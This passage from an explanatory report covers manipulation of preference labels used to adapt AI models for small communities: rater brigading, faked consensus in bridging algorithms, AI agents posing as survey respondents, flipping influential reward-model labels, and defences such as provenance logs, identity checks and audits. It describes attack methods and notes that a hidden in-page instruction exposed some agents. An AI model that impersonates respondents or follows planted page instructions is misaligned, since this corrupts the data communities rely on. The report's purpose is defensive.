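| 100 from A, all helpful | 100% | 0.29 | No |
| 90 from A helpful, 10 from B not helpful | 90% | 0.22 | No |
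| 50 from A helpful, 50 from B not helpful | 50% | 0.17 | No |

A note with unanimous support from only one camp does not reach the threshold, but replacing ten of those supporters with ten from the other camp takes it well past that. Those ten can also block the note by rating it unhelpful, so a small camp has a kind of veto here too.

### Blocking helpful notes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (November 2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues tested how easily a minority can use that power. They ran X's published code on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. A typical dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X. The researchers set each note's true helpfulness themselves so they could count the system's mistakes.

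Even when every rater was honest, 30–40% of helpful notes went unpublished in the more favourable conditions, and over 80% did when raters differed widely in how generous they were. In a separate test where each of 2,000 people rated all 2,000 notes, only 1.3% of helpful notes went unpublished, which suggests that missing ratings cause much of the error.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated honestly except when they saw a note that deserved publication, which they usually marked down. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, every published note was unhelpful. Coordinated raters marked down only the helpful notes that leaned one way. Once they made up about 20% of raters, the share of targeted notes that reached the public fell from around 20% to around 1%, while other notes were almost unaffected.

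The share of bad raters needed to suppress notes depended on how honest raters behaved. If honest raters' opinions were polarised, or they mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. In the most resistant conditions, it took 19%.

Community Notes filters out people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. The filter caught most uncoordinated bad raters while they were rare, but failed once they reached about 12%, because by then they were changing the outcomes it used to judge everyone. When bad raters coordinated, most of the people it removed were honest.

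In a sample of 40, 5–20% is two to eight people. The percentages may not transfer exactly, since the simulated notes averaged 92 ratings each, the bad raters could recognise a helpful note more reliably than real people can, and X also runs other checks. Still, there is some evidence of similar behaviour on the real platform. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they were protecting. Notes on 84 posts from Conservative accounts lost their public status more often than usual. This does not prove the five accounts caused it, and X did not respond to Indicator's questions.

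Larger groups have openly tried the same thing. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note, which lost its "helpful" status about a day later. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals from that channel and one other.

### Faking agreement between opposing sides

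A bridging rule is meant to make it harder to push a bad note through, since an attacker needs support from both sides. In *Gaming Consensus*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) from Stanford University and X examined how much harder it is. They ran all their tests as simulations using X's public record of 127 million ratings, without affecting the live site.

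The system infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings, so accounts under common control can appear to hold opposing views and make their agreement look like consensus. Among notes that scored below the median and had at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% could pass the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings if the accounts could appear anywhere on the spectrum of viewpoints. The share was 7.0% within the narrower range that simulated accounts actually reached. No note that the system had already classed as unhelpful could pass with so few added ratings.

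Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for keeping ten accounts with verified phone numbers. They also found that an added "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If everyone who likes a note is on one side of the neutral viewpoint, a low rating from someone further out on that side makes the fitted line steeper, which can raise the line's value at the neutral viewpoint.

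Before the paper appeared, X introduced a defence in which it asks some contributors to rate particular notes and recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the original, X does not show the note. An attacker therefore needs enough accounts that X will ask several of them by chance. Under the team's cost model, asking 1% of users would multiply the number of accounts needed by 100.

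Other checks look for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculate scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and require at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the spectrum. Selvam and colleagues expect the four-rating requirement to add little, because the attacking accounts already appear on both sides. Looking for accounts that rate together should work better the more often someone reuses them. A note that wrongly appears in public also attracts new ratings, which may remove it again. None of this makes it harder for a real minority to block a note.

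### Local norms and compromises

A small community has far less evidence about who usually disagrees with whom. Suppose 40 members judge five pairs of answers each, drawn at random from 100 pairs. Any two members then have an average of 0.25 pairs in common, and usually none, so the organisers can't tell which members think alike. If everyone judges the same five pairs, the organisers can compare all the members but learn about only five pairs. A practical design would probably combine a few shared pairs with many others, though this would reduce coverage somewhat.

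X's use of requested ratings is easier to copy. A forum that picks its respondents at random and assigns them the pairs to rate already collects only requested ratings.

Organisers could also avoid unstable clusters by defining the groups before anyone votes, for instance by using the forum's records to separate newcomers from established members. This makes the result reproducible, but gives whoever defines the groups the power to decide who has a veto. A few votes can also change a small group's result considerably. If 24 out of 30 established members and eight out of ten newcomers support a statement, its Polis score is 0.59. Five more opponents among the newcomers lower the score to 0.41, while overall support falls only from 80% to 71%. Fake respondents would therefore have the most influence if they claimed to belong to the smallest group.

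A more basic difficulty is that bridging rules favour common ground, while a local correction is meant to capture how a community differs from everyone else. Both are possible if members throughout the community support the distinctive norm. In the opioid recovery forums that Mittal and colleagues studied, members frowned on prescriptive advice. Newcomers and long-standing members might well agree on that, even if the general public does not. Requiring agreement among the forum's own groups would then keep the norm, but counting outsiders as another group would let them veto it. Organisers who want to learn a local norm should therefore form the groups from eligible members only.

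The aims conflict when the community is divided. If 30 members mostly want blunt answers and ten mostly want gentle ones, neither preference meets a bridging rule, and the organisers may discard the labels on tone. The local correction for bluntness then stays near zero, so the preferred tone depends on the base preference model. The ten members get what they wanted without persuading anyone if that model scores gentle answers higher, as in the earlier example, but they gain nothing by blocking agreement if it scores blunt ones higher.

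Statements that pass the rule may also be bland. Members of both groups would probably support statements such as "answers should be accurate", which a general preference model already reflects. Community Notes shows a similar tendency. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) analysed a year of its data and concluded that the features that make it credible also limit it on polarising topics. People may also not feel well represented by common ground. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a different voting method than by one from Polis.

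The single spectrum in Community Notes could be another poor fit. Selvam and colleagues warn that with more dimensions, the system might look for agreement across differences in tone or humour instead of ideology. On a health forum, tone may be what members disagree about, while their votes divide mainly over something else, such as trust in doctors. Support from both sides of that division would not show agreement between members who like bluntness and those who don't.

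For a small community, bridging is therefore more useful for checking a fitted correction than for choosing which labels to fit. The organisers can fit the correction to all the labels and then compare its predictions with the choices of each predefined group. If most members of every group prefer the adapted model's answers, the correction probably does not serve just one faction. If 80% of one group and 10% of another want blunt answers, a single setting will disappoint many people whichever rule selects it, so the forum could let each member choose the tone instead.

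## Provenance records, identity checks and audits

A provenance record stores, alongside each label, who gave it, what channel it came through, and whether anyone altered it afterwards. Organisers need to know who gave each label to compare an adapted model's predictions with the choices of newcomers and established members. Recording the channel lets them check whether, for example, half the answers came through one faction's private chat.

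### What to record

| Field | What it contains | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | A random code, the same for all of one person's labels | Whether a few people supplied most of the labels |
| Recruitment route | The invitation, notice or shared link that brought the person | Whether people from one route answered unlike the rest |
| Proof of membership | How and when the organisers confirmed it, and who vouched | Whether everyone was eligible when the call went out |
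| Time | When the person opened the page and when they answered | Whether answers arrived in bursts or implausibly fast |
| Item shown | The question, both responses, their order on screen, and any items skipped | Whether someone skipped items until a favoured subject appeared |
| Label | The original choice | Whether the stored labels reproduce the published correction |
| Later edits | The old and new values, who made the change, when and why | Whether anyone altered labels after collection |
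| Model versions | Every model trained on the label | Which models need repair if the label proves false |

For labels built from votes, organisers should also keep dated vote totals. In the earlier example, the label remained after the brigade's four votes were deleted. Dated totals would show when the reply overtook its rival, so the organisers could exclude the pair.

How respondents are recruited can greatly affect the quality of a sample. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They suspected 8% of the Prolific respondents of using AI to write answers, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents, but none of the Prolific respondents, had closely related IP addresses, which may indicate coordination.

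Larger studies disagree about how common AI respondents are, but also find big differences between platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents and reports agents in 11–16% of Mechanical Turk samples and at most 1% elsewhere. Two of its authors work for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person.

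Contributors can protect their records with a digital signature, a code that their device computes from the record and a secret key. Anyone can then check that the holder of the key approved that exact record. Organisers can expose deletions by including in each entry a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, and publishing the latest fingerprint. If someone removed an old entry, the fingerprints would no longer match.

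A valid signature proves where a label came from, but not that the contributor read the answers or sincerely preferred the one they chose. A faction member who votes tactically can produce a valid signature, and so can an AI agent that has the key.

### What identity checks establish

An identity check may establish that an account belongs to a real person, that this person has no other account in the sample, or that they belong to the community, but few checks establish all three.

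| Check | A real person? | Only one account? | A member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching by members | Usually, if the voucher knows them | Weak evidence | Yes, if the voucher is honest |
| Official identity document | Yes, though remote checks can be fooled | Yes, if organisers compare documents | Only if membership depends on a fact in the document, such as residence |
| Personhood credential | Yes, when issued | One for each issuer accepted | No, unless the community issues it |
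| Live test | Yes, while AI cannot pass it | Only if everyone takes it at once | No |

Vouching suits small communities because members may recognise one another. Its weakness is that the people who vouch may themselves be dishonest. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of such systems, treats the question of who verifies the verifier as central to identity checking. If each newcomer needs two vouchers and each established member may vouch for three people, a faction of ten established members can admit 15 fake respondents, more than the 11 that reversed the 55–45 poll. If the record includes the vouchers' codes, an auditor who finds one fake can examine everyone else the same people admitted.

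Official documents are better at exposing duplicates, but they reveal far more personal information than the organisers need. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues warn in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that AI can fake a selfie with a matching driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Phone numbers and email addresses are weaker still because one person can easily obtain several.

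Adler and colleagues propose a credential that proves its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is real and has not already received a credential. When the holder joins a forum, their device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The holder gets a pseudonym that works only on that forum, so they cannot register twice with the same credential. Neither the issuer nor other websites can trace what they do there.

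Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that no single institution gains too much power. If a small forum accepts credentials from four issuers, three people could register 12 accounts, again enough to reverse the 55–45 poll. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this but exclude anyone who cannot get its credential. The design also allows local issuers, so a community could check membership itself and issue its own credentials.

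### Live tests and rented people

A live test uses a task that people can do and AI systems cannot. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025), in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, hid a number in a short video of random black and white dots. Any single frame looks like noise, but people can see the number because it moves differently from the background. In an online survey, 181 of 182 people (99.5%) entered the right number, taking 10.7 seconds on average. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed all ten attempts, and explaining the trick to them did not help.

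Those models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the test may not work for long. Bleeker and Gotsch acknowledge that a specialised program could compare the frames and recover the number. They also published 100 videos, which an attacker could look up. They have not established whether the flicker can trigger seizures, and people with poor sight may be unable to take the test. Both are serious drawbacks on a health forum. Passing the test also shows only that a person was present for a few seconds, so an agent could complete the rest of the survey.

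Having everyone take a test at the same time, and repeating it regularly, makes it harder for one person to run several accounts. Idena, a cryptocurrency network that aimed to give each person one account and one vote, held such a test every one to three weeks. Participants had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) report in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* that between August 2019 and May 2022, bots failed to create fake accounts and one person could rarely pass as two people.

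Yet by May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least 40% of the accounts. Most of them were paying real people to pass the test and hand over their secret keys. The reward for taking part was only $2 to $14 each time, but that was enough to make this worthwhile. In survey work, people have similarly bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts on Facebook, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

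Checking that each account belongs to a different person does not show that the answers are independent, but it does make an attack more expensive. If people rented out their accounts for $2 to $14, 11 verified respondents would cost $22 to $154, compared with 55 cents for 11 AI agents. Requiring respondents to have been members before the call went out would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

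### Detecting AI respondents from their answers

Organisers who cannot check identities may hope to recognise AI respondents by their answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie built the ASURRE benchmark to test this in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026). They took three surveys from before 2020, when every respondent was certainly human, and had AI agents imitate individual respondents across all the written questions.

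Each detector's score was the chance that it rated an AI respondent as more suspicious than a human one, so guessing would score 0.5. Existing detectors did well on answers that a model wrote from the question alone, and the best detector on each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93. Against agents that imitated a particular person, most detectors were near chance, and the best scores from each test averaged only 0.61.

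Wang and colleagues raised this average to 0.75 with a simple method that considers a respondent's answers together. It measures the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely the answers match the questions, and how many questions the respondent answered. Agents tended to write answers of similar length and to fill in optional questions that people skipped. The method compares each respondent with five known humans on these measures and uses the most suspicious one.

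Even this improved method raises many false alarms. When Wang and colleagues set it to flag 5% of humans, it caught 27.7% of the agents. Suppose 100 real members and 11 fake respondents answer a forum's poll:

- The detector flags five real members (5% of 100) and three fakes (27.7% of 11), so most of the people it flags are real.
- If the organisers discard everyone flagged, eight fakes remain. In the 55–45 poll, an attacker would then need about 14 fakes on average instead of 11.
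- If only one respondent in 100 is fake, the organisers flag about 18 real people for every fake they catch.

A stricter setting that flags 1% of humans catches only 15.5% of agents. The clues are also weaker when people write little. On the survey with the shortest answers, the method caught 10.5% of agents at the 5% setting, fewer than existing detectors did. Wang and colleagues recommend having a person review flagged responses instead of rejecting them automatically.

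Organisers can also check how respondents enter their answers. Xu and Malkin looked for respondents who copied survey text and pasted in long passages from elsewhere. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of respondents gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions, and some seemed to have disabled the block. In tests by Rilla and colleagues, logging pastes exposed two commercial agents every time but none of the free ones. The free agents did follow an instruction hidden in the page, invisible to people, which exposed them. Organisers therefore need several kinds of check, and an attacker who learns which checks they use can adapt to each.

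### Auditing a sample of 200 labels

An audit can test how much a result depends on particular people without first deciding who is fake. Suppose 50 members of the health forum each judge four pairs of answers. Of the 200 resulting labels, 108 favour blunt answers and 92 favour gentle ones. Thirty members joined through random invitations, 12 through a pinned notice and eight through a link in a private chat. Six of those eight answered within 20 minutes of one another and always chose the blunt answer.

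The auditor starts by refitting the local correction with one contributor left out at a time, then one recruitment route, then one burst of arrivals. The results below assume a neutral base preference model with bluntness as the only feature.

| Labels used | Blunt | Gentle | Share for blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 108 | 92 | 54% |
| Without any one contributor, at the lowest | 104 | 92 | 53% |
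| Without the random invitations | 54 | 26 | 68% |
| Without the pinned notice | 84 | 68 | 55% |
| Without the chat link | 78 | 90 | 46% |
| Without the burst | 84 | 92 | 48% |

The contributors who came through the chat link decide the result together, though none of them does alone. Removing one person at a time would have missed this because the rest of the group masks each person's effect, so the auditor needs the recorded routes and times to choose which groups to remove. Organisers should define what counts as a burst of responses before they see the answers, so that they can't adjust the definition to get a result that suits them.

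Next, the auditor compares the result with a small sample that someone else collects independently. Suppose 30 newly drawn members judge one pair each and 14 (47%) prefer the blunt answer, which gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 65%. This is enough to show that the chat group, which chose the blunt answer 94% of the time, is not typical, but not enough to show whether the forum as a whole prefers blunt or gentle answers.

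The auditor then finds the labels that decide the outcome, using the same influence ranking that identified the two votes on Chatbot Arena. The auditor checks the records to see whether these labels share a route or a subject, and reads the text to see whether the blunt answer was also the more accurate one. If it was, members may have been choosing accuracy instead of tone.

Software can help choose which labels people should review in larger datasets. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) broke a reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features, picked out 32 related to safety, and ranked preference pairs by how those features differed between the two responses. Removing the lowest-ranked pairs improved the model's safety judgments. Reversing the labels on the highest-ranked pairs worsened them, so the ranking would be just as useful to an attacker choosing which labels to reverse.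 Shi and colleagues used about 102,000 pairs, but a forum with only 200 could read them all.

Finally, the organisers publish how many contributors it would take to reverse each norm the correction has learned. In this sample, blunt answers lead by 16 labels. Removing five contributors who always chose bluntness, or adding five who always chose gentleness, would reverse the lead. So would three existing contributors switching all their labels from blunt to gentle. Three newcomers with four labels each could reverse a norm that rests on ten unanimous labels about one medicine. Attackers could use these numbers to work out how many contributors they need, so the organisers should publish them only after the recruitment window has closed.

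### Why genuine agreement looks like collusion

The audit shows that the six members in the burst matter, but not whether they colluded. On large platforms, researchers look for accounts that behave too similarly for chance to explain. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarises researchers' proposal to detect such coordination and make the audits transparent. Detection works best when each account has a long history.

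Each person in the forum's sample gave only four labels. Even if everyone judged the same four pairs, which makes comparison easiest, two members choosing independently at the overall rates would agree on all four about 6% of the time. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs of members, so nearly 80 of those pairs would match perfectly by chance. Investigating all of them would mean suspecting most of the honest members.

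With 20 shared items per person, chance matches would almost disappear, but the forum would need 1,000 labels. Sincere people with the same strong taste would still match. For example, six members who always prefer blunt answers would give the same labels as six who had agreed to choose them.

Submission times and internet addresses provide further evidence, though both can have innocent explanations. A newsletter can bring many readers at once, and patients in one hospital may share a network. Ohlhaver and colleagues had the same difficulty with Idena, where some groups of linked accounts were cooperating willingly and others were under one person's control. They concluded that detecting controlled accounts could not be separated from the broader problem of preventing collusion.

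Organisers can act before settling this question. Without accusing anyone, they can report that the preference for bluntness disappears when labels from the chat link are excluded, and they can collect more labels through random invitations.

### Removing labels and restoring an earlier correction

If the organisers find a fake respondent, they can drop that respondent's labels and refit the local correction. The correction has few weights, so refitting takes seconds, and the result is the same as if the labels had never been in the sample. Refitting does not undo other effects, such as early votes that changed how later members voted.

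Refitting the correction also does not repair a language model already trained on its scores. Developers have to retrain that model or return to an earlier version. The same applies when a small model has used the false labels to produce thousands of new ones. The organisers can use the model-versions field to identify which models to replace, provided they also record which labels each small model produced.

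If the organisers keep every earlier correction and a list of the labels used to fit it, they can roll back quickly. Suppose the forum first fitted a correction to the 120 labels from random invitations and added the other 80 later. If the organisers begin to doubt the labels from the chat link, they can restore the first correction while they investigate. Rolling back helps only if the earlier correction did not use the suspect labels. It also sets aside the honest labels from the pinned notice until the organisers refit.

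Removing labels can also be a way to manipulate the result. In this sample, excluding the labels from the chat link changes the majority from blunt to gentle, so anyone who prefers gentle answers has a motive to call the link suspicious. Organisers should agree on the grounds for exclusion before they see its effect. They should also mark excluded labels with the reason instead of deleting them, so that contributors can appeal.

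### The cost to privacy

A detailed provenance record can endanger contributors if the wrong people obtain it. On an opioid recovery forum, it could reveal that a particular person had judged advice about relapse at two in the morning. Replacing names with random codes gives little protection if the other fields identify people. For example, a record might list the month each contributor joined (60 possible months), their recruitment route (three routes) and the day they answered (14 possible days). That makes 2,520 combinations for 50 contributors. If people are spread evenly across them, about 98% have a unique combination.

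Recording only the route and the week leaves six combinations, with about eight people in each, but an auditor cannot find a 20-minute burst in weekly data. The organisers could keep exact times until the audit ends and then replace them with weeks. They could also give the membership checks to one person and the labels to another, so that neither alone can connect a name to an answer. Logs of keystrokes and pasted text are riskier because they may capture private material that the contributor never meant to submit. A count of pastes may be enough.

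Identity checks can also distort the sample they are meant to protect. A faction that makes up 10% of a forum can expect at most 18% of the sample when half of the other members accept an invitation. If the organisers demand an official document and the other members' acceptance rate falls to 20% because they fear exposure, that limit doubles to 36%.

Some people cannot pass an identity check. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification, and note that refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. They add that people may fear their speech will be linked to their identity even when the technology prevents it. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues more broadly against relying on digital identity, because it leaves people vulnerable to exclusion, theft and coercion. It considers alternatives such as the pseudonym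 party, where people show that they are distinct individuals by attending in person. Pseudonym parties would suit a local club, but members of a recovery forum may not want to be seen together.

In such a forum, a moderator whom members already trust could confirm each randomly drawn person's identity and give them a code. Once contributors have had time to withdraw, the moderator could destroy the list that links names to codes. An auditor could still refit the model with each code's labels left out in turn, but nobody could find and remove a named person's labels.
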